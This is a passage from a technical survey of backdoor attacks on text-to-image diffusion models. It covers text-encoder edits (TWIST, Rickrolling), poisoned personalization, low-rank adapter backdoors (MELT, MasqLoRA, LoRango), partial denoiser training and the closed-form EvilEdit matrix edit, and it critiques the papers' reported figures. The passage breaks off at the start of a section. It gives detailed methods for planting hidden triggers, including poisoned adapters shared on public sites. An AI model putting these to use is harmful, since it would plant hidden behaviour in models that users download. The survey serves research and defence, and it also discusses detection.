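Li and colleagues describe TWIST's success rate as a 78% improvement over the best method from 2024. That method is EvilEdit, which edits matrices in the denoiser, and the difference is 78 percentage points. The gain over Rickrolling is 0.65 points, which is too small to mean anything. Their tables also give two different success rates for turning dogs into cats, 93% and 100%, on the same version of the model and with the same FID. TWIST does show that an attacker can match Rickrolling while changing about a fiftieth of the weights.

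The low score for EvilEdit also needs caution. *REDEditing* (2025), another paper on weight-editing backdoors, gives it 82.0%, and Lin and colleagues measured 37.1% with a ViT. Rickrolling's scores are more consistent across the same three papers, at 90.35%, 80.4% and 95.4%. There is therefore solid evidence that the text encoder is an effective place for a backdoor, but the claim that it is far better than the part of the denoiser EvilEdit changes rests mostly on one weak re-run.

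TWIST worked best when the edited layer was in the middle of the encoder, and much less well when it was near the input or the output. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the middle layers carry the most abstract features. Part of the reason may also be that an edit close to the output leaves few later layers to turn the shift into usable embeddings.

TWIST worked on other models too. The dog-to-cat swap succeeded at least 98% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL. It succeeded 95% of the time on FLUX.1, a newer model, where Li and colleagues edited a different type of text encoder, T5. Clean images degraded more on that model, with FID rising from 29.48 to 32.75. When Li and colleagues ran Rickrolling, it scored 79% on XL and 0% on version 2.1, compared with 91% on version 1.5. The failure on 2.1 may only mean that the method needed adjusting to a different encoder.

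In most of these tests the trigger is the word "dog", so every user who asks for a dog gets a cat, and the change is hardly hidden. Li and colleagues also tried a special symbol as the trigger, which did not affect ordinary requests for dogs, and a rare accented letter, which succeeded 95.4% of the time. They describe a more plausible use for common-word triggers in advertising, where the general name of a product brings up one brand. Users have little reason to complain because they still get the right kind of product. When Li and colleagues planted five backdoors at once, the average success rate was still 91.6%.

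Users of open models often add low-rank adapters to get a particular subject or style, which might disrupt a backdoor. Li and colleagues tested the dog-to-cat backdoor with ten adapters from a public sharing site. With five adapters unrelated to dogs, TWIST still succeeded 88% of the time on average, and Rickrolling 81%. With five adapters for drawing dogs, the averages fell to 64% and 50%, but the results varied widely. One adapter disabled both attacks completely, while TWIST succeeded 97.4% of the time with another. An adapter can evidently break a backdoor when the two link the same word to different images, but users can't rely on this.

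### Borrowing the tools of personalization

Rickrolling and TWIST both start from a target that the attacker can put into words, but an attacker can also specify a target with pictures by using personalization. This is a popular way to teach a model something new, such as the user's own dog, from a few photographs. The user pairs the photographs with a label, often written "[V] dog", and the model learns to draw that dog whenever a prompt contains the label. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that pairs the label with the wrong pictures. If the attacker pairs "[V] dog" with photographs of a pink backpack, the label becomes a trigger for the backpack.

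Huang and colleagues tested two personalization methods, which change different parts of the model. Textual Inversion gives the label a new token. The text encoder looks up every token in a table of starting vectors before its first layer. Textual Inversion adds one row to this table, 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and adjusts only that row until the frozen denoiser draws the object. The researchers call this a "nouveau-token" attack.

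DreamBooth builds the label from existing tokens. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, the text encoder is frozen, so training changes the denoiser rather than the label's embeddings. They call this a "legacy-token" attack. It changes only one module, but by far the largest. The personalization attack in the comparison by Li and colleagues changes 860 million weights, so it must be a legacy-token attack.

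| Attack | What changes | Number of weights | Needs pictures of the target | Runs the denoiser in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | The whole text encoder | 123 million | No | No |
| TWIST | One matrix in the text encoder | 2.36 million | No | No |
| Textual Inversion | The vector of one new token | 768 | Yes | Yes |
| DreamBooth | The denoiser | 860 million | Yes | Yes |

The number of weights an attack changes is a poor measure of how much computation it needs. Textual Inversion changes by far the fewest weights, but training it requires running the denoiser, because only the denoiser's errors show whether the new vector works. Rickrolling changes 160,000 times as many weights, but its training doesn't run the denoiser.

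### Why a new token works better than an old one

Huang and colleagues planted ten backdoors with each method, combining two labels with five kinds of object. They generated 100 images for each backdoor and used CLIP to measure whether each image was closer to the label's ordinary meaning or to the attacker's object. Textual Inversion succeeded at least 99% of the time in all ten cases, while DreamBooth's success rate ranged from 44% to 100%.

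The difference was much larger on clean prompts. Huang and colleagues asked the altered models for seven ordinary objects without using the trigger. After Textual Inversion, the models drew the right object at least 99% of the time on average, and the untouched model was also nearly always right. After DreamBooth, the averages ranged from 54% for dogs down to 6% for fridges. One DreamBooth model, whose target was a drinks can, drew cans perfectly but almost never drew any other object they asked for, which is damage to the model more than a hidden behaviour.

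Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker attack to a conflict. The word "dog" already has a meaning for the denoiser, which is then trained to draw a backpack for "[V] dog" while still drawing dogs for "dog". The model may draw either one in a given image. A new token has no earlier meaning to overcome. It also can't affect clean prompts, because none of the old weights change and a prompt without the new token produces the same embeddings as before.

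An attacker can train the denoiser without doing as much damage as DreamBooth did. BadT2I trained the same part with a loss term that preserves clean behaviour, and FID rose by less than 4%. The poor results may therefore be due more to this use of DreamBooth than to existing tokens in general.

In the 2023 version of *Personalization as a Shortcut*, Huang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 99.3% for the new-token attack across 15 categories, compared with 69.4% for BadT2I. The BadT2I figure is exactly the average of the two object-swap rates in Zhai and colleagues' paper, so it probably comes from there and not from a new test. The comparison doesn't show which attack would succeed more often under equal conditions, because the judges and targets differ and BadT2I had the harder task of overriding a word the model already knew.

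Four to six pictures are enough for the attack, provided nearly all of them show the target. Huang and colleagues kept the training set at six pictures and varied how many showed the attacker's dog instead of the car or fridge named in the label. Textual Inversion almost never produced the dog when one or two pictures showed it, but did so at least 98% of the time when five did.

The wording of the trigger affects how easily people notice the backdoor. In one case, the new token was a single made-up word that stood for a certain can. Adding "car" after it produced cars with the can's texture, which could reveal the backdoor. A new token can also stand for a phrase of ordinary words. Huang and colleagues tied "beautiful car" to a particular dog, and the model still drew normal pictures for either word alone.

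Textual Inversion can also go slightly beyond a written prompt. It learns the new vector from pictures, and the vector doesn't have to match any existing word, so it can make the denoiser generate a particular backpack that a written description would only approximate. Huang and colleagues present this precision as the main advantage of their attack, but their success rate counts any backpack as a hit. Only their example images show how closely the results resemble the backpack in the photographs.

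They consider a new token hard to find because the encoder's dictionary has tens of thousands of entries and the victim doesn't know which one is new. That is true for someone who has only the altered files. Someone who also has the original dictionary could compare the two and find the extra entry at once.

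## Models with several text encoders, and low-rank adapters

The text encoder is a small part of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In newer models, text encoders can have billions of weights, so retraining only the text encoder can mean changing more weights than version 1.5 has in total. With a low-rank adapter, an attacker can add a backdoor while leaving nearly all of those weights unchanged. Adapters are also small files that users routinely download from strangers, which gives the attacker another way to reach a victim.

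### How current models read the prompt

For a few years, developers kept adding encoders. As Chen and colleagues describe, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) has two versions of CLIP, the CLIP-L used in version 1.5 and the larger CLIP-G. Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5-XXL, a much larger language model, to these. FLUX.1 has two encoders and HiDream-I1 has four.

Several later models use one large language model instead. Alibaba built its first Qwen-Image on Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, as Willison reported in *Qwen-Image* (2025). Its successor uses the newer Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The 9B version of FLUX.2 [klein] has a text encoder nearly as large as its denoiser, with 8 billion weights compared with 9 billion, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*.

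| Model | What reads the prompt |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP-L |
| SDXL | CLIP-L and CLIP-G |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | Two encoders, including T5-XXL |
| HiDream-I1 | Four encoders, including a Llama language model |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Qwen3 with 4 billion weights |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | Qwen3 with 8 billion weights |

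These encoders are still separate modules. The download page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B* lists the text encoder in its own 8.05 GB folder, which someone could replace without changing the denoiser. In Qwen-Image-2.0, Alibaba kept the weights of the encoder, Qwen3-VL, frozen, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression and cuts generation steps from 40 to 4*. The denoiser learned to follow an existing encoder, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

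In the 4B version of FLUX.2 [klein], the denoiser receives vectors from three layers of the language model used as the text encoder, according to mlx-community's *FLUX.2-klein-4B-bf16*, a conversion of the model for Apple computers. An altered encoder would have to imitate the target at three layers instead of one.

Download counts give only a rough idea of which open models people use. In August 2026, Hugging Face showed 962,000 downloads for Z-Image-Turbo, a model with 6 billion weights. A month earlier, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had 43,100, according to xychen0335's collection *Diffusion*. SDXL has a large following because for a long time it was the only model people could both run and train on an ordinary home graphics card, according to xakep.ru's *Прорыв или нет?* (2026), a Russian overview of image models. Its users produced thousands of retrained versions and tens of thousands of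 mixtures of them.

Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1, with 7 billion weights, in September 2026, as Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Black Forest Labs followed in October with a model of 5.6 billion weights, described in gen-ai.news' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). Research on backdoors lags behind these releases. The attacks in this section were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and none was tested on a model whose only encoder is a large language model.

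### What a low-rank adapter changes

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. A low-rank adapter leaves $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns. For an incoming vector $x$, the layer then computes

$$(W+BA)\,x = Wx + B(Ax).$$

The number $r$ is the rank. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have $r(m+n)$ weights, while $W$ has $mn$.

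A 1,280 × 1,280 matrix has 1,638,400 weights. A rank-4 adapter for it has 4 × 1,280 = 5,120 weights in each of $A$ and $B$, or 10,240 in total, which is 0.625% as many as in the full matrix.

The saving makes the adapter less flexible. Whatever the input, it can shift the layer's output only along combinations of the $r$ columns of $B$. TWIST's edit to the text encoder has the same form with a rank of one, so a low rank doesn't rule out a backdoor.

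A small adapter can also change many weights in the finished file. The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W$, and a user can add it to $W$ permanently. All 1,638,400 entries of $W$ may then differ from the original, although the attacker trained only 10,240 numbers.

### Which encoders have to change

Chen and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 3 because its three text encoders differ greatly in size. CLIP-L has 123 million weights, CLIP-G has 695 million, and T5-XXL has 4,766 million. Together they have 5,584 million, more than five times as many as the whole of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

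The researchers trained each of the three encoders separately, using the teacher-student losses from Rickrolling. They then generated images with all seven combinations that had at least one altered encoder, to find the smallest set of altered encoders that worked as well as altering all three. The trigger was a look-alike letter. The targets were five whole scenes, five replacement objects, four styles and three actions.

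When the target was a whole scene, altering the two CLIP encoders succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 98% for altering all three encoders. The two-encoder attack probably did worse because a clean T5-XXL still encodes the user's own scene, so the denoiser receives conflicting information. Chen and colleagues conclude that this target requires altering all three encoders, but they also report that pairs including T5-XXL did well. If an attacker has to alter T5-XXL, leaving out one of the CLIP encoders barely reduces the number of weights to alter, because T5-XXL has 85% of the encoders' weights.

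Altering CLIP-G alone was enough to replace an object, with a success rate of 100%. Backdoors that targeted styles or actions required altering both CLIP encoders, which worked as well as altering all three text encoders. The success rate was almost 100% for styles but only 76% for actions.

The result for objects is surprising because two clean encoders still processed the user's prompt. The position of the trigger may explain part of it. For object swaps, the look-alike letter was inside the word "dog", so the clean encoders received a misspelled word and may have given the denoiser only a weak description of a dog. For whole scenes, the letter altered one random word and left the rest of the prompt readable. A trigger elsewhere in the sentence would be a harder test of whether CLIP-G can override the other two encoders. The classifier also checked only for the new object, so a picture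 containing both a bird and a dog would count as a success.

Chen and colleagues suggest that actions are harder because the denoiser also strongly affects how two figures interact. Their CLIP scores fit this explanation. Images from the attacked model scored 23.19 for matching the target action, close to the clean model's reference score of 23.18. The clean model's scores for whole scenes are so high that they probably come from prompting it with the target directly. If the reference score for actions was measured the same way, the attack worked about as well as asking for the action directly, and the remaining failures come from the denoiser or from the model that judged the images.

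Which encoder controls objects may also differ between models, since TWIST replaced objects on FLUX.1 by editing T5 alone. An attacker therefore can't assume that CLIP-G, or any other particular encoder, controls objects in every model, and it would be a mistake for a defender to treat the remaining encoders as harmless.

### Adapters in place of full training

Chen and colleagues then repeated the attacks with low-rank adapters on the smallest effective set of encoders. They call this method MELT (Multi-Encoder Lightweight Attacks). They added the adapters to the attention and feed-forward layers and kept the original weights frozen.

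| Target | Encoders altered | Full training of those encoders | MELT | FID with MELT (clean model: 24.46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | All three | 5,584M weights, 97.8% success | 11.40M weights, 99% success | 25.01 |
| Object | CLIP-G | 695M, 100% | 6.32M, 99% | 24.78 |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 818M, 99.6% | 8.06M, 100% | 24.29 |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 818M, 76% | 8.06M, 77% | 24.54 |

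MELT matched full training for every type of target. Chen and colleagues report that it trains fewer than 0.2% of the encoders' weights, although the adapters for whole scenes come to 0.204%. For an object, training only CLIP-G accounts for an eightfold reduction, and using an adapter instead of training that encoder in full accounts for a further 110-fold reduction, to 0.9% of its weights.

The tests are large enough to show that adapters work, but the differences between the methods are too small to rank adapters against full training. For whole scenes and styles, the researchers drew 50 captions for the success test, so one image changes the success rate for any one target by about two percentage points.

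The evidence that clean prompts still work is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues report CLIP scores on clean prompts close to the untouched model's 15.03 and take this as a sign that the attack does no harm. But Struppek and colleagues measured nearly the same score, 15.7, for images unrelated to the text. A working model should score much higher on its own prompts, so the images and captions may have been paired incorrectly for scoring. FID, measured on 10,000 images, is sounder evidence, but it shows only that the pictures still look normal.

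The appendix extends the test to two other models, with one scene, one object and one style as targets. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, MELT trained 1.74 million weights and succeeded at least 97% of the time on each target. On SDXL, it trained 8.06 million weights and succeeded 94.23% of the time on the scene and every time on the object and style. Rickrolling succeeded 90.38% of the time on the same SDXL scene. These rates would match 49 and 47 successes in 52 images, so the difference may be only two images.

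Older attacks on the denoiser did much worse on SDXL than on version 1.5 in this comparison. EvilEdit fell from 100% to 46%, and the personalization attack from 92% to 6%. The attacks may have needed adjusting for SDXL. Chen and colleagues list the same weight counts for these attacks on both models, although SDXL's denoiser is much larger, so at least some of the counts must be wrong. EvilEdit's 100% on version 1.5 widens the already large range of published scores for that attack.

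Chen and colleagues say MELT addresses the heavy resource demands of training several encoders, but they report no training times or memory use, and each prompt still has to pass through the full encoder.

### A backdoor inside a useful adapter

MELT uses adapters to make training lighter, but users also download adapters as finished files. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that popular adapters on the sharing site Civitai can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or millions of times. An attacker can hide a backdoor in an adapter that people install for its advertised function, without needing them to replace the base model or its text encoder.

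The attack, MasqLoRA, hides its trigger in ordinary language. With one adapter, the model generates a particular kind of car when the prompt contains "car", but a cat when an everyday adjective comes before "car". The adapter is a single small download, but the attack is not strictly single-module because the file changes both the text encoder and the denoiser.

Simply training an adapter on mislabelled pictures didn't work. When Lyu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of example and used the ordinary denoising loss, the backdoor succeeded 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They attribute this to a conflict in meaning, because a low-rank change has difficulty separating two prompts that have very similar embeddings but must produce completely different images.

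MasqLoRA therefore adds a loss on the embeddings, similar to Rickrolling's backdoor loss. It pulls the trigger's embedding towards the clean encoder's embedding of the target and away from the embedding of the adapter's normal subject. The training also gives poisoned images more weight at the noisiest steps, where the broad layout forms. With these changes, the success rate rose to 99.8% on version 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

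The comparison doesn't prove that low rank was the obstacle. On version 1.5, the plainly poisoned adapter had 15 million weights and MasqLoRA had 28 million, so they differed in capacity as well as in training. A separate test is more convincing, because MasqLoRA's success rate was low without the embedding loss. When that loss was too strong, the adapter produced cats even for the plain word "car".

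Lyu and colleagues measured the success rate precisely, with 5,000 triggered images for each of three targets, but all of these images came from one short sentence with different starting noise. The clean images came from a second sentence, and their CLIP score was 31.42, close to the 32.36 of an adapter without a backdoor. These tests provide little evidence about longer prompts in which the trigger phrase is a small detail.

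Adapters for artistic styles were harder to backdoor, with success rates from 75.1% to 88.1% across six styles and six categories of disturbing content. Loading four backdoored adapters together lowered the success rate from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles, and clean images followed their prompts less well.

A reviewer can find this kind of backdoor by examining adapters one at a time, if they try the right phrase. Lyu and colleagues suggest comparing the embeddings of related phrases, such as "car" with and without an adjective, before and after loading the adapter. An ordinary adapter changed the similarity between the phrases only slightly, while the backdoored one reduced it sharply when the trigger word was used. When run on the text encoder, this check needs no images, so a reviewer could try many common words with the adapter's main subject.

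A new adapter has no clean copy to compare it with, so the base model serves as the reference. A difference from the base model isn't suspicious by itself, because adapters are meant to change the model. Lyu and colleagues show the drop in similarity on an example but don't measure how many harmless adapters would raise a false alarm.

### Two adapters that misbehave only together

*LoRango* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University and three other institutions, describes a backdoor that needs two adapters. Each adapter works as described when used alone. Loading both triggers the backdoor, and the model makes a change that nobody requested, whatever the prompt. Even a thorough check of each file on its own would miss this.

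One adapter adds a faint pattern to the signals inside the denoiser. The other contains two branches that respond in opposite ways and normally cancel out. The pattern stops them from cancelling, and the remaining signal steers the image towards the target.

This depends on the denoiser's nonlinear layers. When a user loads two adapters, their weights simply add up, and in a purely linear network their effects would add up too. Some of the denoiser's layers multiply one signal by a gate computed from another, which lets the first adapter control the second. The researchers describe the joint effect as

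$$I = y_{S+P}-y_S-y_P+y_\varnothing ,$$

where $y$ stands for the output with both adapters, with either one alone ($S$ or $P$) and with neither ($\varnothing$), always for the same prompt and starting noise. If the effects merely add up, $I$ is zero. Ordinary adapters can interact as well, so a value other than zero isn't proof of an attack.

Matched pairs of adapters produced the target 97.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% of the time on SDXL. Loaded alone, the same adapters did so 2.8% to 4.6% of the time. Each figure comes from 3,000 images judged by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller tests covered changes to an object, a style, a material and the structure of a scene, and each type of change succeeded at least 98% of the time.

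Single adapters occasionally activated the backdoor, which may help an inspector detect it, since harmless adapters produced no activations in testing. At a rate of 2.8%, 100 independent images would include at least one showing the target about 94% of the time. The inspector would still have to recognise the target. Image models often produce odd pictures, so someone who doesn't know the target could easily dismiss one in a hundred.

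Other adapters didn't reliably stop the attack. With four unrelated adapters also loaded, success rates were between 87% and 99%. The pairs also worked without retraining on RealVisXL, a model compatible with SDXL. When the researchers made four pairs and combined adapters from different pairs, only 0.5% of the images moved towards a target at all.

Evidence on models without a U-Net is limited. *LoRango* gives success rates of 95% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX.1, but with 20 images per model, these are 19 and 16 successes. MasqLoRA's rates in the same test were only 20% and 25%, though its designers built and tested it for older models, and it may need adjusting for newer ones.

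The attacker has to persuade a victim to load two particular files together, which is harder than getting them to install one popular adapter. Publishing a subject adapter and a matching style adapter side by side might be enough, but the experiments don't measure how often users would combine them. The misbehaviour would also appear in nearly every image, so a user would notice it quickly, but might think the two adapters were incompatible.

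Testing every combination of adapters is impractical for a sharing site. A collection of 1,000 adapters has 499,500 pairs, and an attack could in principle need three files instead of two. A user needs to test only the combination in use, and doesn't have to search for a secret phrase because an ordinary prompt is enough to trigger the backdoor.

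## Changing a small part of the denoiser

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing about 2% of the denoiser's weights. Researchers have done this in two ways. Some train a few blocks on poisoned pictures and freeze everything else. Others find new values for the matrices that feed the prompt into the denoiser, which takes no pictures and often no training. Training blocks can enable the denoiser to generate a picture it could not generate before, whereas changing the matrices can only redirect a prompt to something the denoiser can already generate.

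### BadBlocks: training one end of the U-Net

The U-Net in Stable Diffusion first shrinks the grid of latent positions, leaving a coarse description of the picture, then enlarges the grid and fills in detail. The enlarging half, called the upsampling stage, is a sequence of blocks. Most of these blocks contain ResNet layers, which combine each position with its neighbours; transformer layers, which bring in the prompt through cross-attention; and normalization layers, which rescale the signals to keep them in a steady range.

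In the BadBlocks attack, Wu and colleagues train 18 million weights in the upsampling stage, which make up 2.1% of the denoiser and 1.7% of the whole model, and freeze the rest. They identify the final upsampling block as the critical one. They train on ordinary captioned pictures mixed with poisoned pairs, in which the caption contains the trigger and the picture is the target. The attack uses the ordinary denoising loss, so unlike BadT2I it doesn't need a second copy of the denoiser to imitate.

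The last block could plausibly be enough for a fixed picture. It has its own cross-attention layers, so it can respond to the trigger directly, and no later block can undo its effect on the noise estimate.

| Model | Attack success rate | FID, clean model | FID, BadBlocks | Structural similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.95% | 17.98 | 18.78 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.82% | 24.74 | 22.23 | 0.71 |
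| Realistic Vision 4.0 | 99.97% | 19.97 | 19.37 | 0.81 |

Wu and colleagues counted successes by how closely the output resembled the target picture, using structural similarity and LPIPS, which uses a trained network to measure how different two images look. The success rates are nearly perfect, but structural similarity was lower than in the attack by Jiang and colleagues that alters both the encoder and the denoiser, where it reached about 0.94 to 0.95. The two papers used different targets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that BadBlocks reliably produces a recognisable version of the target rather than an exact copy.

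Clean images got about 4% worse on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and slightly better on the other two models. As with BadDiffusion, the improvement probably comes from the extra training on clean images.

BadBlocks also worked with other kinds of trigger, succeeding 97.8% to 99.0% of the time with five text triggers that included look-alike letters and ordinary words. Freezing most of the denoiser again protected clean images. FID was between 17.9 and 20.0 with freezing and between 26.2 and 31.8 without it, while success rates were almost the same. Wu and colleagues label the unfrozen attack Rickrolling, but it can't be the attack by Struppek and colleagues, which never changes the denoiser and raised FID by only 3%. More likely, Wu and colleagues trained the denoiser with Rickrolling's kind of trigger.

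BadDiffusion had failed with some samplers. BadBlocks succeeded about 98% of the time with all six sampler settings in a test based on VillanDiffusion.

### Which layers the backdoor needs

Wu and colleagues then trained the three kinds of layer separately and in combination. No single kind was enough to plant the backdoor, and the paper contradicts itself about which pair is. According to the text, training the normalization and transformer layers together plants the backdoor but lowers image quality, while the ResNet layers preserve it. According to the caption of the matching graph, an effective attack needs at least the ResNet and transformer layers. Both versions include the transformer layers, as one would expect, because these are the only layers in the block that take the prompt as input.

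When Wu and colleagues trained an entire U-Net on poisoned data, the normalization layers changed the most, but training only those layers did not plant the backdoor. How much a weight changes therefore does not reliably indicate how much the backdoor depends on that weight.

Training more blocks did not reliably improve the attack, and training too many weakened it. Wu and colleagues conclude that some parts of the network are especially sensitive to backdoors. But BadT2I trained the whole denoiser, and its patch appeared up to 98.8% of the time, so training more weights does not in itself weaken an attack. Wu and colleagues' result may depend on their use of the plain denoising loss, with which only the clean pictures in the training data help preserve the additional blocks' old behaviour.

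Wu and colleagues report that when less than 10% of the data was poisoned, the model still produced the target, but not in good quality. They attribute this to the small capacity of a single block and see it as a restriction on the datasets an attacker can use. It restricts someone who slips pictures into another person's dataset much more than the attacker they describe, who must control the training to freeze the other blocks and can therefore choose any share of poisoned data.

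### STEDiff: some weights and some steps

*STEDiff* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the previous paper, goes further. It argues that most of the effort in the usual backdoor training goes into weights and denoising steps that hardly matter.

Pan and colleagues base their claim about weights on gradients, which determine how far and in which direction each weight moves at each training step. They observed that planting a backdoor makes gradients build up abnormally in part of the network, which they call the enrichment phenomenon. An attacker could then train only that part.

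Each step corresponds to a noise level, and training normally covers the whole range, from nearly pure noise to nearly finished pictures. According to Pan and colleagues, only a limited subset of these steps is critical for planting a backdoor, and training on the others adds little. They used both findings to build a faster attack and a detector that looks for the same unevenness.

Other work also suggests that some steps matter more than others. Lyu and colleagues gave poisoned images more weight at the noisiest steps when they trained MasqLoRA. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025) found that trigger words disturb the activity inside a backdoored model more than other words do, most of all in the first steps of generation. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes backdoors that disrupt the noise estimates between neighbouring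 steps, but only in certain stretches of the process. These last two findings show when a backdoor takes effect during generation, which is relevant to which steps an attacker could leave out of training but does not settle it.

Even if gradients do build up in particular weights, and this kind of training therefore puts the backdoor there, a backdoor could also be put in other weights. TWIST plants one in a single matrix of the text encoder, and the attacks below use matrices spread throughout the denoiser. A defender who inspected only the weights where ordinary training tends to put a backdoor would miss both.

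### Calculating the change instead of training it

Training finds new weights through many small corrections, but for some changes a formula gives the best weights directly. Research on language models first applied this idea to backdoors. *BadEdit* (2024) treated planting a backdoor as knowledge editing, the same task as correcting one stored fact.

In an image model, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers are the natural matrices to edit, because everything the denoiser receives from the prompt passes through them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so it has 32 of these matrices, with 19.2 million weights in total.

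Let $W$ be one of the matrices, $c$ the embedding of the trigger and $v$ the output that the attacker wants for it. The attacker looks for a new matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\lVert W'c-v\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is small when the trigger produces the wanted output. The second term sums the squared changes to all the entries, so it keeps $W'$ near the old matrix, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so.

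To solve this, write $W'=W+\Delta$ and let $e=v-Wc$ be the gap between the wanted output and the present one. The objective becomes $\lVert \Delta c-e\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2$. At its minimum the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero, which gives

$$(\Delta c-e)\,c^{\top}+\lambda\Delta=0 ,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta\,(cc^{\top}+\lambda I)=e\,c^{\top}.$$

Now try a solution of the form $\Delta=s\,e\,c^{\top}$, where $s$ is a number. Because $c^{\top}c=\lVert c\rVert^2$, the left side becomes $s\,(\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda)\,e\,c^{\top}$. It equals the right side when $s=1/(\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2)$, so

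$$\Delta=\frac{(v-Wc)\,c^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

The objective is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so this is the best possible answer and no further training can improve it. For any input $x$, the new matrix gives

$$W'x=Wx+\frac{c^{\top}x}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}\,(v-Wc).$$

An example in two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let $c=(2,2)$, $v=(-3,7)$ and $\lambda=2$. The old output for the trigger is $(2,2)$, so the gap is $(-5,5)$. Since $\lVert c\rVert^2=8$, the denominator is 10, and

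$$\Delta=\frac{1}{10}\begin{pmatrix}-5\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

- The trigger $(2,2)$ now gives $(-2,6)$, which is 80% of the way from the old output to the wanted one. A smaller $\lambda$ would bring it closer.
- The vector $(1,-1)$ is orthogonal to the trigger, meaning that $c^{\top}x=0$. It still gives $(1,-1)$, exactly as before.
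- The vector $(1,0)$ partly overlaps with the trigger. It used to give $(1,0)$ and now gives $(0,1)$, so the edit has changed an input that has nothing to do with the backdoor.

All four entries of the matrix have changed, but the change has rank one, like TWIST's edit. This is because both rows of $\Delta$ are multiples of the trigger $(2,2)$, and both columns are multiples of the gap. If the attacker edits the embeddings of several tokens at once, the rank of the change is at most the number of tokens.

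The last vector in the example matters most in practice because the embeddings of real words are rarely orthogonal. "Cat" and "kitten" overlap heavily, so an edit aimed at one also moves the other. A small $\lambda$ allows larger changes, with more of these side effects.

### EvilEdit: one formula for 32 matrices

In *EvilEdit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) were the first to use this formula to put a backdoor in an image model. They encode the trigger and the target with the unmodified text encoder to get the embeddings $c_{tr}$ and $c_{ta}$. The desired output for the trigger is what the old matrix produces for the target, $v=Wc_{ta}$. They apply the formula to all 32 key and value matrices, which together make up 2.2% of the denoiser's weights. When the user types the trigger, the rest of the denoiser then receives roughly what it would have received for the target.

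When the trigger is a phrase such as "beautiful cat", the overlap between embeddings causes a problem, because "cat" alone may set off the backdoor. Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore add a term $\lVert W'c_p-Wc_p\rVert^2$ for each word $c_p$ they want to protect. There is still an exact solution, which one can rearrange to

$$\Delta=W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{\top}\Big(c_{tr}c_{tr}^{\top}+\sum_p c_pc_p^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

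For a single trigger embedding, the change still has rank one, but the direction it responds to is now less aligned with the protected words. In the example above, protecting $(1,0)$ reduces its shift from 20% to 15% of the gap, while the trigger's shift falls only from 80% to 77%.

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that makes "beautiful cat" produce a zebra. A ViT image classifier detected a zebra in all 1,000 images generated from prompts with the trigger. FID on clean prompts was 16.29, compared with 16.16 for the untouched model. With five backdoors in one model, the success rate was still 99.5%, although each added backdoor moved the images from clean prompts further from the original model's.

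A second version uses Textual Inversion to learn an embedding for a target picture, then applies the same formula. It also succeeded every time, but the classifier accepted any zebra, so the test doesn't show that the attack can reproduce a particular photograph.

The choice of $\lambda$ is a weak point. At the smallest value that Wang, Guo and colleagues tried, the model no longer worked on clean prompts, as one would expect when the matrices are almost unconstrained. Their evidence that the backdoor survives further training is also unclear. They report a success rate of up to 90% after 1,500 steps in one place and up to 80% in another, while their graph runs to 15,000 steps.

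Published success rates for EvilEdit range from 12.75% to 100%, and the formula may explain part of this variation. Wang, Guo and colleagues calculate the edit from the trigger phrase alone, and they tested the attack on one short sentence, "a photo of a" followed by the trigger. But CLIP's embedding of a word also depends on the words before it, so in a longer prompt the trigger has a somewhat different embedding $x$, and the edit moves it only in proportion to $c^{\top}x$. *REDEditing* used 100 varied prompts and measured 82%. That test also seems to have used Stable Diffusion 2.1, because the same figures appear in a comparison that the paper says used that version. Context can't explain all of the variation, however, because a retest in the SemBD paper, described below, again gave 100%.

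### REDEditing: moving the surroundings along with the object

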